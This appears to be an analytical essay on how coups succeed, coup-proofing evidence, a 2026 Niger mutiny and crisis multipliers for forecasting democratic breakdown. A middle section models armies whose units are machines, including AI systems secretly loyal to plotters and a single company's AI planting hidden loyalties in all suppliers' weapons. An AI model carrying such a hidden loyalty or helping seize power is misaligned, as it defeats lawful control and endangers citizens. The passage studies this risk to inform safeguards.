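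Orbach argues that Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. In Germany in July 1944, the plot against Hitler collapsed once the radio announced that he was alive. Both sides had assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he lived.

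These cases are compatible with a coordination theory that allows for ideology. A Japanese officer who did not revere the emperor could still expect other officers to obey the emperor. WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* quotes Singh's similar account of Spain in 1981, where King Juan Carlos defeated the coup by condemning it on television in his military uniform.

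Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is a harder case for Singh. Soldiers seized the state broadcaster, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Singh could reply that the plotters failed to convince anyone that they had won. That may be true, but the theory can easily explain any outcome this way afterwards. A stronger test would measure officers' expectations before the winner was known, but this is rarely possible.

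### A model with ten units

A small model makes the theory more precise. Suppose a commander thinks that a coup has probability p of winning. Backing a coup that fails costs the commander an amount a, perhaps through a prison sentence. Backing a government that falls costs b, perhaps through dismissal. Backing the winner costs nothing. The expected cost of joining the coup is then a(1 − p), and the expected cost of staying loyal is bp. Joining is the cheaper choice if

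p > a / (a + b)

If a is 3 and b is 2 (invented figures), the commander switches sides when the coup's chance of winning passes 60 percent.

Suppose an army has ten equally strong units. The plotters command two, and the commanders of the other eight must decide at the same time whether to back the coup. The coup succeeds if more units back it than oppose it, and the government survives a tie.

If each of the eight commanders expects the others to stay loyal, all eight stay loyal, because joining the coup would mean certain defeat. The coup then fails by eight units to two. If each expects the others to join, all eight join, because staying loyal would mean certain defeat. Both outcomes are stable because no commander can gain by changing sides alone. Either can happen whether or not the commanders like the government.

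Real commanders are less certain about one another. Suppose each thinks every other undecided unit has the same independent chance of joining. With these penalties, a commander joins the coup when that chance passes about 47 percent. At 40 percent, the expected penalty is 1.26 for joining and 0.58 for staying loyal. At 50 percent, it is 0.68 for joining and 1 for staying loyal. If exactly three of the other seven join, the commander's own choice decides the winner, so neither choice carries a penalty. A broadcast that raised everyone's estimate from 40 to 50 percent would increase the coup's support from two units to ten.

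The rival theories change different parts of the model. In the battle theory, units are weighted by strength, so two units with most of the tanks might win alone. In the election theory, commanders also incur a penalty for backing a side they oppose. If that penalty is 1, commanders who dislike the plotters join only when the coup's chance of winning exceeds 80 percent, and if it is 2 or more, they never join. In this model, Singh's claim that ideology doesn't matter means that this penalty is usually small compared with the penalty for losing.

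### What private information adds

The model has two stable outcomes and does not predict which one will occur. Models called global games can often narrow down the outcome by giving each officer a slightly different private impression of the situation. An officer on the borderline between joining and staying loyal does not know whether colleagues rate the coup's chances higher or lower. When the differences in impressions are small, that officer should treat every number of joiners, from zero to all seven of the others, as equally likely.

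In the example, the expected penalty is 3 × 3/8, or 1.125, for joining and 2 × 4/8, or 1, for staying loyal. Staying loyal is slightly safer, so the coup fails. If the penalty for opposing a successful coup rose from 2 to 2.5, joining would be safer. A small change in the penalties can therefore reverse the outcome, even if nobody's political views change.

Public events matter more than their content alone would justify, because officers also learn from them what their colleagues know. Casper and Tyson (2014) apply this to protests in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*. In their model, members of the elite learn from a large protest that the public is dissatisfied, and each knows that the others have seen it. They "overreact" to the protest because it helps them coordinate. Casper and Tyson also found that protests had a stronger effect on coups in countries with free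 media.

Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, considers what officers learn over time. If a government survives a coup attempt, every officer knows that it is fairly strong and that the others know this too. Officers may then not try again, however dissatisfied they become, because none expects the others to join. This could help explain why new governments are especially vulnerable. It also suggests that an army can be very discontented even during a long period without coups.

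### Replacing units with machines

A machine with a fixed loyalty acts the same way whoever seems likely to win, so a broadcast cannot make it change sides. Suppose machines replace some of the eight undecided units in the example, and the remaining commanders know how those machines will behave. The machines might obey the plotters' leader, defend the lawful government, or do nothing in a crisis. Joining is the better choice for a human commander only if the commander thinks each of the other undecided human units is likely enough to join, and the table shows how likely that must be.

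| Units replaced | Loyal to the plotters' leader | Loyal to the law | Inactive in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Two | 25% | 63% | 44% |
| Four | Coup wins without any of them | No reason to join | 39% |
| All eight | Coup wins | Coup fails | Coup wins |

If four machines are loyal to the plotters' leader, the coup has six of the ten units and no longer needs to persuade anyone. If the four machines are loyal to the law, the coup needs all four remaining human units. The government then survives if even one of their commanders stays loyal, so nobody has a reason to risk joining.

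Inactive machines help whichever side is already acting. In the version with private impressions, four inactive machines are enough to make joining the coup the safer choice. If all eight are inactive, the plotters' two units face no opposition.

As machines replace undecided people, there are fewer expectations to manipulate, and the outcome depends more on who controls the larger force. The battle theory may therefore describe coups with machines better than coups with soldiers. Fear of bloodshed between soldiers might also be a weaker deterrent if most of the losses were machines.

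Loyalty to the law is harder to build than the table implies. A machine would have to decide which orders were lawful, and Singh notes that coup leaders now usually deny staging a coup and claim to be defending democracy. If the machine relied on official messages to decide, control of information would matter again. In another scenario, described by Forethought, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, and some of the robots obey illegal orders.

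### Could 10 percent be enough?

On AXRP, Tom Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of the machines were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. In the ten-unit model, one unit acts, nine do nothing, and the coup wins by one to nothing. The claim depends on several assumptions:

- Machines make up almost the whole force. In the model, a single human unit willing to defend the government would produce a tie and save it.
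- The loyal machines act together, and nobody discovers their loyalty beforehand.
- No lawful authority can order the inactive machines to intervene before the plotters are securely in control.
- A tenth of the force is enough to control the government and deal with resistance from police and civilians.

Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson explains that a small group of soldiers can win because the majority may not know it is one. Soldiers who hesitate can still change their minds within hours, but machines designed to remain inactive would stay that way unless someone with the authority to change their instructions did so in time. Forecasters have to judge separately how likely it is that all these conditions would hold.

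Machines would still need people to repair and supply them, and those technicians could refuse to cooperate, as soldiers have in the past. A refusal would probably do little to stop a coup that lasted only hours, since the machines could be armed and ready beforehand, but it would be a much greater obstacle to holding power for years. In Forethought's scenario, robots can replace manual workers as well as soldiers, so this problem does not arise. Until robots can do that, the people who maintain a ruler's machines would have some power over the ruler.

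Another objection is that armed forces buy from several suppliers, whose systems might not act together. Davidson accepts that this has helped prevent arms manufacturers from staging coups, because several companies would have had to collude. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider for the same reason.

Whether using several suppliers makes a coup less likely depends on what the uncorrupted machines do. Suppose five suppliers each provide two of the ten units, and plotters have an independent 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of corrupting each supplier's systems. If the uncorrupted machines resist the coup, the plotters need at least three suppliers, and their chance of success is about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent if there were only one supplier. But if the uncorrupted machines do nothing, adding suppliers makes a coup more likely,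 because the plotters need only one and have a 23 percent chance of corrupting at least one of the five.

The suppliers might not be independent either. Davidson thinks one to three companies could end up with the most powerful AI systems. If one company's AI designed the weapons that every supplier sold, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all of those weapons.

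## Coup-proofing and its record

Coup-proofing is what rulers do to stop their own armed forces from removing them. Plotters need most of the armed forces to join them or stay out of the way, so rulers try to ensure that some units will fight back. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examines the governments of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia, which seemed to have mastered coup-proofing. Quinlivan counts 15 successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad seized power in November 1970 and kept it until he died in 2000.

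### The main measures

Counterbalancing means creating armed bodies outside the army's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. Rulers usually keep some of them near the capital, where a coup would be decided. These bodies can themselves threaten the ruler. When the Syrian president Hafez al-Asad fell seriously ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, which had four brigades and were the largest force in Damascus. Asad suspected that Rifaat meant to succeed him and moved other special units into the city, which forced Rifaat to back down after a standoff of about a month.

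Many rulers also promote officers for loyalty, often choosing relatives or members of their own ethnic or religious group. Quinlivan shows why a small group can't supply a whole army. Asad's group, the Alawites, made up 12 percent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of the population. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered about 14 per 1,000 Syrians (0.12 × 0.114). Northern Ireland needed about 20 per 1,000 during its conflict. A ruler with a small group therefore has to save its members for the posts that matter most in a coup.

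Overlapping security agencies watch the army and one another. In 1973, Iraq's only security chief nearly overthrew the government, and the regime then created more agencies.

Rotation moves officers to new posts before they can build a following, and purges remove them. *Purging Militaries* introduced a dataset of 1,007 military purges in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers may fail to distinguish purges from ordinary reshuffles, which may be a reward, a punishment or neither.

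Paying officers gives them less reason to rebel, but a better-funded army is also more capable of a coup. A ruler can also rely on foreign protectors, who have few ties to local officers but answer to another government.

Quinlivan's list also includes good technical training, which can help protect a ruler even though it might seem dangerous. Well-trained officers are more aware of a coup's risks and assume they may have to defeat the ruler's special units in battle. They therefore try to recruit more units, which requires more messages and increases the chance that someone will discover the plot.

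### Why a simple comparison misleads

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) points out that neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than 30 years, yet no specialist would have called them equally safe from coups. Syria's government had to work constantly to prevent them, while France's did not.

They scored each country's underlying risk using the strength of its civil society, the legitimacy of its political system and whether it had had a successful coup in the past ten years. Their data covered 167 countries between 1960 and 2000. The quarter of country-years with the lowest scores had about one coup or attempt every 195 years, and the quarter with the highest scores had one every seven. (Part of this gap is built in, because they chose components that were already known to go with coups.)

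Belkin and Schofer looked at counterbalancing in 124 countries from 1966 to 1986. Countries with higher coup-risk scores did more of it. But countries with more coups in the previous decade did less, and the difference grew when both measures were in the same model. They suggest that effective counterbalancing prevents coups, so the countries that rely on it most can have no coups on record.

Comparing countries that have rival forces with those that don't can mislead badly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 high-risk countries each have a coup attempt in 16 percent of years without a rival force and 8 percent with one. Another 100 low-risk countries have attempts in 0.5 percent of years and have no rival forces. If 75 of the high-risk countries create rival forces, those 75 average 8 percent and the other 125 countries average 3.6 percent. Rival forces halve the risk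 in the countries that create them, but the comparison makes them appear to more than double it.

### Do rival forces work?

Researchers try to correct for this by accounting for other causes of coups, but their results conflict. The table shows the main findings summarized in *Coup-proofing* (Jin 2024), along with those of *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018).

| Study | Measure | Coup attempts | Success of attempts |
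|---|---|---|---|
| Powell, 2012 | Number of ground combat organizations | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Powell, 2012 | Presence of paramilitary forces | Fewer | Less likely |
| Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015 | Number and balance of forces | Fewest with two equally strong forces | Least likely with two equally strong forces |
| De Bruin | Security forces outside military command | No fewer, and more likely in the year after a new force is created | Less likely |

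Some of the disagreement comes from the data. Earlier studies often counted regular forces such as marines as rivals to the army, and they relied on a yearbook whose coverage was inconsistent. Erica De Bruin built a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records whether each force reports to the regime separately from the military. This measure is closer to what counterbalancing means, so De Bruin's results deserve more weight.

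De Bruin also examined 16 cases to see why coup attempts fail. Rival forces mattered mainly because they gave some soldiers a reason to resist, and much less because they made it harder for units to coordinate. For example, a presidential guard that expects the plotters to disband it has a reason to fight even if the coup seems likely to succeed.

This finding is more convincing because plotters choose when to act. If rival forces only scared off plotters with poor chances, attempts would become rarer and the rest would succeed about as often as before. De Bruin found the reverse. Some plotters must be misjudging the resistance they will face, or be angry enough to try anyway. In an interview with Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin emphasizes the army's resentment of its rivals.

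The effect on a ruler's total risk depends on both numbers. Suppose there are 4 attempts per 100 country-years and half succeed, which gives 2 successful coups. If a rival force cuts the success rate to a third, there are about 1.3. But if creating the force also doubles the number of attempts in its first year, that year's figure is about 2.7, and the ruler only breaks even at the end of the second year. (The reductions and increases are invented.)

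A new force may seem more dangerous than it is, because a ruler may create a guard after hearing of a plot, and that existing plot could lead to a coup attempt the next year. The type of force also seems to matter. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin's later book links new militias and intelligence services to a higher risk of coup attempts but finds no significant link for presidential guards or militarized police.

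Other work agrees that coup-proofing protects rulers more than it ends plotting. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing stops one coup from leading to another and gives rulers more time, but their risk of a coup remains high. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) find that in the same region the best strategy depends on who is plotting. Counterbalancing and a larger share of spending on defence worked better against elite officers, who benefit most from military budgets, than against lower-ranking combat officers.

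### When rulers purge

A purge may provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement and took over the country within 17 hours.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers therefore purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, rather than when they are most afraid of one. In Sudduth's model, officers have a probability p₁ of winning if they rebel now and p₂ if they wait. A purge of size c reduces the second probability to p₂/(1 + c). They rebel at once if

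p₁ > p₂ / (1 + c)

Suppose a coup by a group of officers would have a 10 percent chance of success now and a 30 percent chance next year. The ruler can purge enough of them to cut next year's chance to 10 percent without giving them a reason to rebel now. If their chance is already 30 percent now, any purge gives them a reason to rebel before it weakens them.

Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. These leaders purged rival officers in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one year in ten. Leaders who had taken power in a coup were more likely than others to purge in their first five years. They were also less likely to lose power to a coup in their first two years, probably because their success had just shown that enough of the army supported them. New leaders who had taken office by other means faced an unusually high risk of a coup and purged least.

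The results also imply that for each percentage point a leader's coup risk rose above the country's usual level, the odds of a purge, or of a more senior one, fell by about 9 percent. If rulers purge in safe years, a simple comparison will show few coups after purges and make purges look more effective than they are, which is the opposite of the bias in Belkin and Schofer's data. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) applies a similar argument about timing to counterbalancing, so studies of rival forces could also be biased in either direction.

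### The cost in war

Coup-proofing can make an army worse at fighting wars. According to Belkin and Schofer, Saddam Hussein executed generals who had won battles, because their popularity made them dangerous. Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt studied wars between states from 1967 to 1999 and found that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse its forces did on the battlefield. They argue that coup-proofing discourages initiative and makes it harder for units to work together.

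Rulers who fear coups may also govern states that would fight badly anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much coup-proofing weakens an army. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) offers better evidence because it compares units from the same country, and the same army at different times. Iraq fought poorly for most of its war with Iran, when Saddam Hussein restricted training, centralized command and promoted officers for loyalty. Its best units improved late in the war, after he relaxed these practices.

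Quinlivan describes how this happened in the Republican Guard. In 1987, facing possible defeat, the regime expanded the guard to 28 brigades, transferred competent officers into it and recruited far beyond Hussein's own circle. The guard became Iraq's most important attacking force, but it was no longer an exclusive group of loyalists. After the Gulf War, Hussein created a Special Republican Guard to protect the regime from other forces, including the ordinary guard.

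Foreign troops overthrew Hussein in 2003, and rebels overthrew Hafez al-Asad's son Bashar in 2024. Because neither regime fell to a coup, a forecaster who looked only at coups would count both as successes for coup-proofing.

Coup-proofing also causes problems in civil wars, and Powell (2017) argues that it does the most harm when a ruler is afraid to send the protective units away from the capital. De Bruin adds that rival forces make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, since each side has troops willing to fight. But Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) suggest that purging senior officers could deter later unrest by showing that the regime can identify and remove powerful opponents. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, warns that firing top generals may either make it easier for a ruler to go to war or weaken the ruler's own military.

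### Niger, August 2026

Niger's ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, commanded the presidential guard before he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), senior officers with personal ties to Tchiani then rose to sensitive posts, while junior officers and frontline soldiers bore the burden of a worsening war against jihadists.

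On the night of August 28–29, 2026, soldiers took fellow soldiers hostage at the air base in Niamey, Niger's capital. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) cites state media as saying there were "hundreds" of mutineers. Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) notes that they also attacked the presidential palace and the national broadcaster, which suggests they wanted more than better conditions.

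*Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (Asadu, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent to retake the base and that it was unclear who was in control until Russian troops intervened. Russia's Africa Corps had only 200 to 300 people in Niger, but it provided support on the ground and from the air. The analyst added that a foreign force can more easily carry out harsh repression. By late Saturday, the mutiny was over, and the authorities had killed or arrested dozens of soldiers.

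The case fits both parts of De Bruin's finding, since the guard and the Russians did not deter an attempt but helped defeat it. Resentment of the ruler's protectors may have contributed to the attempt, since an expert told DW that soldiers at the front felt they were treated worse than the presidential units. The soldiers also had grievances about food, poor equipment and heavy losses, and might have rebelled even without the guard.

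One case can show that a small foreign force can save a ruler, but not how often this happens. Nobody knows whether the guard would have won alone. The guard's record is mixed, because three years earlier it had removed the president it was supposed to protect. Western troops in Niger did not stop that coup, but they were there mainly to fight jihadists, so comparing them with the Russians reveals little about foreign protectors in general. Tchiani may still be at risk. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* argues that the main threat to the regime now comes from within the military.

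### How democracies control their armed forces

Established democracies rarely build special units to protect a leader from the army. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, an interview after Donald Trump refused to accept defeat in the 2020 election, De Bruin admits never expecting the book to seem relevant to the United States.

Democracies rely partly on officers' professional norms to prevent coups. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1957 that officers who see themselves as experts with a duty to society will leave politics to civilians. The evidence for this is weak. Belkin and Schofer note that many professional armies have staged coups and many unprofessional ones have not. Critics of Huntington add that an unconstrained professional army may decide it could run the country better than the politicians.

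Democracies also divide authority over the armed forces. The US president commands the military, but Congress funds it and cannot approve army funding for more than two years at a time. The Senate confirms senior officers, and state governors normally command the National Guard. Germany's parliament must approve combat missions abroad. Dividing authority this way is a little like counterbalancing, except that none of the forces exists to keep one person in power.

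These arrangements work best against soldiers who act on their own. In a self-coup the president gives the orders, so democracy depends on the norm that soldiers must refuse illegal ones.

Organizations outside the state can also defeat a coup. When the Kapp putsch drove Germany's government out of Berlin in 1920, workers answered with a general strike, and the putsch collapsed. Belkin and Schofer's coup risk score combines civil society, legitimacy and past coups, and it rises as civil society weakens. In their fullest model, which also accounted for income, unrest and whether the government was military, a country's odds of a coup nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in the score. Because the score combines all three factors, this result doesn't show how much each one matters.

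Measuring the effect of any single democratic safeguard is even harder. Stable democracies tend to have professional officers, elected control of budgets and strong civil societies together, and almost none have coups, so comparing them reveals little. Jin's index of coup-proofing leaves out long-established democracies for a similar reason.

LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that the military's influence in government is by far the strongest predictor of a coup, although this influence could be a symptom of weak civilian institutions as well as a cause of coups. In a study of Turkey, Ülgül and Demir conclude that governments in countries with a strong military tradition need several kinds of coup-proofing at once.

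## War, economic crisis and new technology as causes of regime collapse

Base rates for coups and breakdowns usually average over calm and turbulent years. Advanced AI could arrive during a war or an economic crisis, or help cause one, so a forecaster may want to multiply the usual rate by some factor for those years. Researchers have estimated such factors for war and recession, mostly in poor countries and young democracies. There is much less evidence on new technology.

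### War

Defeat in the First World War helped to bring down the monarchies of Russia, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire. *War and the Fate of Regimes* (Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller, 1992) examines whether such cases are typical, using all participation in international wars between 1816 and 1975. It covers only violent regime changes that began within the country, so it excludes governments that the enemy replaced. The risk of such a change depended on whether a state had started the war, whether it won and how heavy its losses were.

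Starting a war can also help leaders stay in power. UC Davis' *Leaders Who Fight Others Stay in Power Longer* describes a study of 648 leaders in 33 countries between the First World War and 1976. Leaders of all kinds stayed in office longer if they started international disputes, and leaders of non-democracies gained the most. Heavy casualties did little to weaken non-democratic leaders' hold on office, but democratic leaders were much more likely to lose office after defeats and heavy losses. Part of the gain may be a selection effect, since leaders presumably start disputes when they expect to win.

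The political scientist Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that rulers of partly repressive regimes risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat, so they keep fighting in the hope of victory. In *War outcomes and leader tenure*, Sarah Croco and Jessica Weeks argue that a war's outcome affects a leader's survival mainly if people blame that leader for entering the war and domestic institutions make removal possible. They consider these conditions more important than whether the leader is a democrat or an autocrat.

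Figures about leaders are a poor guide to whether democracies survive. Britain's prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned after the Suez crisis of 1956, but British democracy continued. After Argentina lost the Falklands War in 1982, the military regime itself collapsed and a democracy replaced it.

Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, cites an estimate from work with Curtis Bell that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly one in four attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. Bell and Sudduth, in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, also found that the risk of an attempt is much higher when the rebels are strong, and that wartime attempts are less likely to succeed. If half of peacetime attempts succeed, more than about 27 percent of wartime attempts would have to succeed for civil war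 to make successful coups more common.

By contrast, Varun Piplani and Caitlin Talmadge found in 2016 that prolonged conflict between states reduced the risk of a coup, perhaps because it keeps officers busy far from the capital. A single multiplier therefore can't cover every kind of war.

### Economic crisis

Naunihal Singh, who explains coups as coordination among officers, has argued that economic growth does not affect whether coups happen. Simple comparisons seem to support this. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Nam Kyu Kim, 2016) argues that inaccurate data hide an effect. Growth is hard to measure in the poor countries where most coups take place, and four standard sources of growth figures correlate with one another at only 0.49 to 0.78.

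Kim used rainfall and temperature as instrumental variables to test whether slumps cause coups. Drought and heat reduce growth in many countries, and plotters cannot cause them, so a link between weather-driven slumps and coups is more likely to be causal. Kim reports in Good Authority that a weather-driven fall of 6 to 8 percentage points in growth raised the probability of a coup attempt by 9 to 11 points. In the simple comparisons, the increase was only 0.08 to 0.6 points. The world has averaged about 4 attempts per 100 country-years since 1950, so an increase of 9 to 11 points would more than triple the average.

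Slumps caused by changes in oil prices had little effect. Kim argues that this is because oil shocks tend to last, so they weaken the government but also leave less for plotters to take over. A bad harvest, by contrast, weakens the government without reducing what the state will be worth in a few years.

The weather method assumes that rain affects coups only through income. But rain may also affect coups by keeping protesters at home, and other researchers have used rainfall to isolate the effect of protests on coups. Schultz and Mankin (2018) add that politics can affect weather records, which depend on people taking readings. These problems make the estimate of 9 to 11 points less certain, but they don't make the simple comparisons more reliable.

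Recessions could also lead to coups through civil war. Satyanath, Miguel and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall to estimate how economic growth affected conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. They found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of conflict the following year by half. The indirect effect on coups is probably small. If the chance of civil war rises from 20 to 30 percent (hypothetical figures) and coup attempts are 82 percent more likely during civil war, the risk of an attempt rises by only about 7 percent.

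Economic shocks can benefit democracy too. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) found that poor rainfall in sub-Saharan Africa was followed by more democratic institutions. A temporary 1 percent loss of income raised democracy scores by 0.9 percentage points. According to Treisman, world recessions also speed up the replacement of leaders. This can lead to democracy in richer dictatorships, but in the 1930s it led several poor democracies back to authoritarian rule. A multiplier that counts regime changes of every kind would therefore overstate the danger to democracies.

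Leaders already in office may use a crisis to take more power. *Economic Crisis and Regime Transitions from Within* (Knutsen and Djuve) studied more than 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2018 and found that economic crises made regime change by insiders more likely. The link held for self-coups and similar changes, but not for liberalization guided by incumbents. *Citizen Action and Elite Responses* (Djuve and Knutsen, 2025) finds that incumbents facing mass protest sometimes democratize to defuse the opposition movement and sometimes use it as an opportunity to transform the regime.

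### Interwar Europe as a test

Little of this evidence comes from rich or old democracies. The years between the world wars are the best test of how such democracies cope, because war damage, the Great Depression and totalitarian movements affected old and new democracies at the same time.

Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017), in *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, counted 44 periods of democracy worldwide between 1918 and 1939, of which 27 ended in breakdown. Among European countries and former British settler colonies, outcomes differed sharply between countries that had been democratic for at least ten years before the First World War and those that had not. The table adds approximate rates, calculated from the dates they list.

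| Ten years of prewar democracy? | Countries | Countries with a breakdown | Breakdowns per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 15 | 12 | 9 |

Denmark was one of the twelve. The Depression hit its small, open economy very hard, but on January 30, 1933, the day Hitler became chancellor of Germany, three of its four main parties agreed on a broad economic settlement. The Danish Nazis won only 1.9 percent of the vote in 1939. The threat was greater in Belgium, where the fascist-inspired Rexist party did well in the 1936 election. When its leader, Léon Degrelle, stood in a Brussels by-election the next year, every other party, including the Communists, backed Prime Minister Paul van Zeeland, and Degrelle lost badly.

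It is hard to say which of the old democracies' advantages protected them. They were generally richer than the new ones and had stronger civil societies, and most had been neutral or victorious in the war. But Germany, Austria and Italy also had highly developed economies and active civil societies, and their democracies fell. Argentina, which was nearly as rich as France, had a coup in 1930. Modern levels of wealth cannot explain why the survivors lasted, because by Angus Maddison's estimates even the United States was poorer in 1929 than Argentina was when its democracy fell in 1976. The interwar years are therefore better evidence about the effects of age and established parties than about those of wealth.

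The clean record also covers only about 250 country-years. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 1.2 percent for each country, or 22 percent over the whole period. It also ends just before the worst shock, Germany's invasion of five of the twelve countries (Denmark, Norway, Belgium, the Netherlands and France) in the spring of 1940. Researchers often leave foreign occupation out of breakdown rates, which is reasonable for predicting whether a democracy will collapse from within. A forecaster who expects AI to make major wars more likely needs to add the risk of occupation separately.

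Several historical comparisons concluded that the Depression did not independently cause democratic breakdowns, partly because it hit surviving democracies such as the Netherlands almost as hard as Germany. *Economic Crisis and Democratic Breakdown in the Interwar Years* (Møller, Schmotz and Skaaning, 2015) objected that this shows only that a slump was not enough by itself to destroy a democracy, and that it could still have raised the risk. The paper fitted a survival model to 37 periods of democracy in 33 countries, 18 of which ended in breakdown.

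Growth in the previous year had no detectable effect on the risk of breakdown, but each percentage point lost from average growth over three years raised that risk by 11.6 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 21 percent. Compounded, a five-point loss raises the risk by about 73 percent and a ten-point loss triples it, though the factor for a ten-point loss could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.7. The United States lost roughly ten points in the Depression, when income per person fell by almost a third in four years.

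Another reason for caution is that nine of the 23 breakdowns Møller and colleagues list came before the Depression, though some of those followed other economic troubles, such as the collapse of Poland's currency before its 1926 coup. Many of the later ones came after Hitler took power, and Germany's example may have contributed to them along with the economy. Møller and colleagues themselves would not expect a crisis to topple democracy in a developed country with a long democratic record. Postwar data are consistent with this, since no democracy in Przeworski and Limongi's richest group broke down after a year without growth.

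### New technology

A new technology spreads over many years alongside other changes, so its effect on regimes is hard to isolate. The most convincing studies measure effects on votes, opinions or protests rather than on regime collapse. Very few regimes have collapsed in circumstances that would let researchers identify a technology as the cause.

Radio in Germany is the best-documented case. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2015) compared areas with better and worse reception. When the Weimar government began broadcasting political news in its own favour, support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and gained control of the radio, the effect reversed within weeks, in time for the last competitive election. Radio helped whoever controlled it, so it was more useful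 to Hitler for consolidating power than for gaining it.

Mobile internet was harder for governments to control. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries with data on the spread of 3G networks. Access to 3G lowered approval of the government, but only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them. Democratic governments are supposed to fall by losing votes, so these losses don't measure breakdown, although some populists who win may later remove checks on their power.

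Technology may matter most in combination with a crisis. Manacorda and Tesei (2020) found in *Liberation Technology* that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns. Effects like this appear mainly when both factors are present, so a forecaster who multiplied separate factors for recession and technology would miss them.

The evidence on military technology covers longer periods and is harder to interpret. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage 2014) covers 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways let states move and supply much larger armies, and precise long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth century. Some scholars argue that rulers extended the vote partly because they needed mass armies. But if democracy depended mainly on that need, it should have weakened sooner and more evenly than it did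 as armies shrank after the Cold War. Autocracies also conscripted millions of soldiers without giving them a meaningful vote.

Studies of automation have likewise focused on elections. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found that Western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may respond less to their citizens once AI replaces citizens' labour, but the argument is theoretical and gives no rate that forecasters could use.

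### Using a crisis multiplier

Suppose a rich, old democracy has a 0.2 percent yearly risk of breakdown, and a crisis triples it to 0.6 percent for five years. The chance of getting through the crisis is 0.994^5, so the risk during it is 3 percent instead of 1 percent. Over 30 years that include one such crisis, the cumulative risk is

1 − (0.998^25 × 0.994^5) ≈ 7.7 percent

| Scenario | Risk over the first five years | Risk over 30 years |
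|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| Risk triples for the first five years | 3.0% | 7.7% |
| Risk rises tenfold for the first five years | 9.6% | 14% |
| Risk triples for all 30 years | 3.0% | 16.5% |

A short crisis has to be extremely dangerous to account for most of the risk in a long-range forecast. Tripling the annual risk for five years adds only about 2 percentage points to the 30-year risk, while tripling it permanently adds almost 11. Whether AI raises the risk temporarily or permanently may therefore matter more than the exact size of the increase.

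The example also counts some of the risk from crises twice if the 0.2 percent comes from historical data, because those data already include recessions and wars. If a fifth of the years in the data were crisis years with triple the risk, the rate would be about 0.14 percent in calm years and 0.43 percent in crisis years. The risk over a five-year crisis would then be about 2.1 percent rather than 3 percent.

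The interwar record is a weak test of the tripling. The old democracies had a 61 percent chance of getting through their 250 country-years without a breakdown, as they did, if the yearly risk was 0.2 percent, and a 22 percent chance if it was 0.6 percent. Their record is therefore less than three times as likely under the lower rate, which is too small a difference to rule out the higher one.

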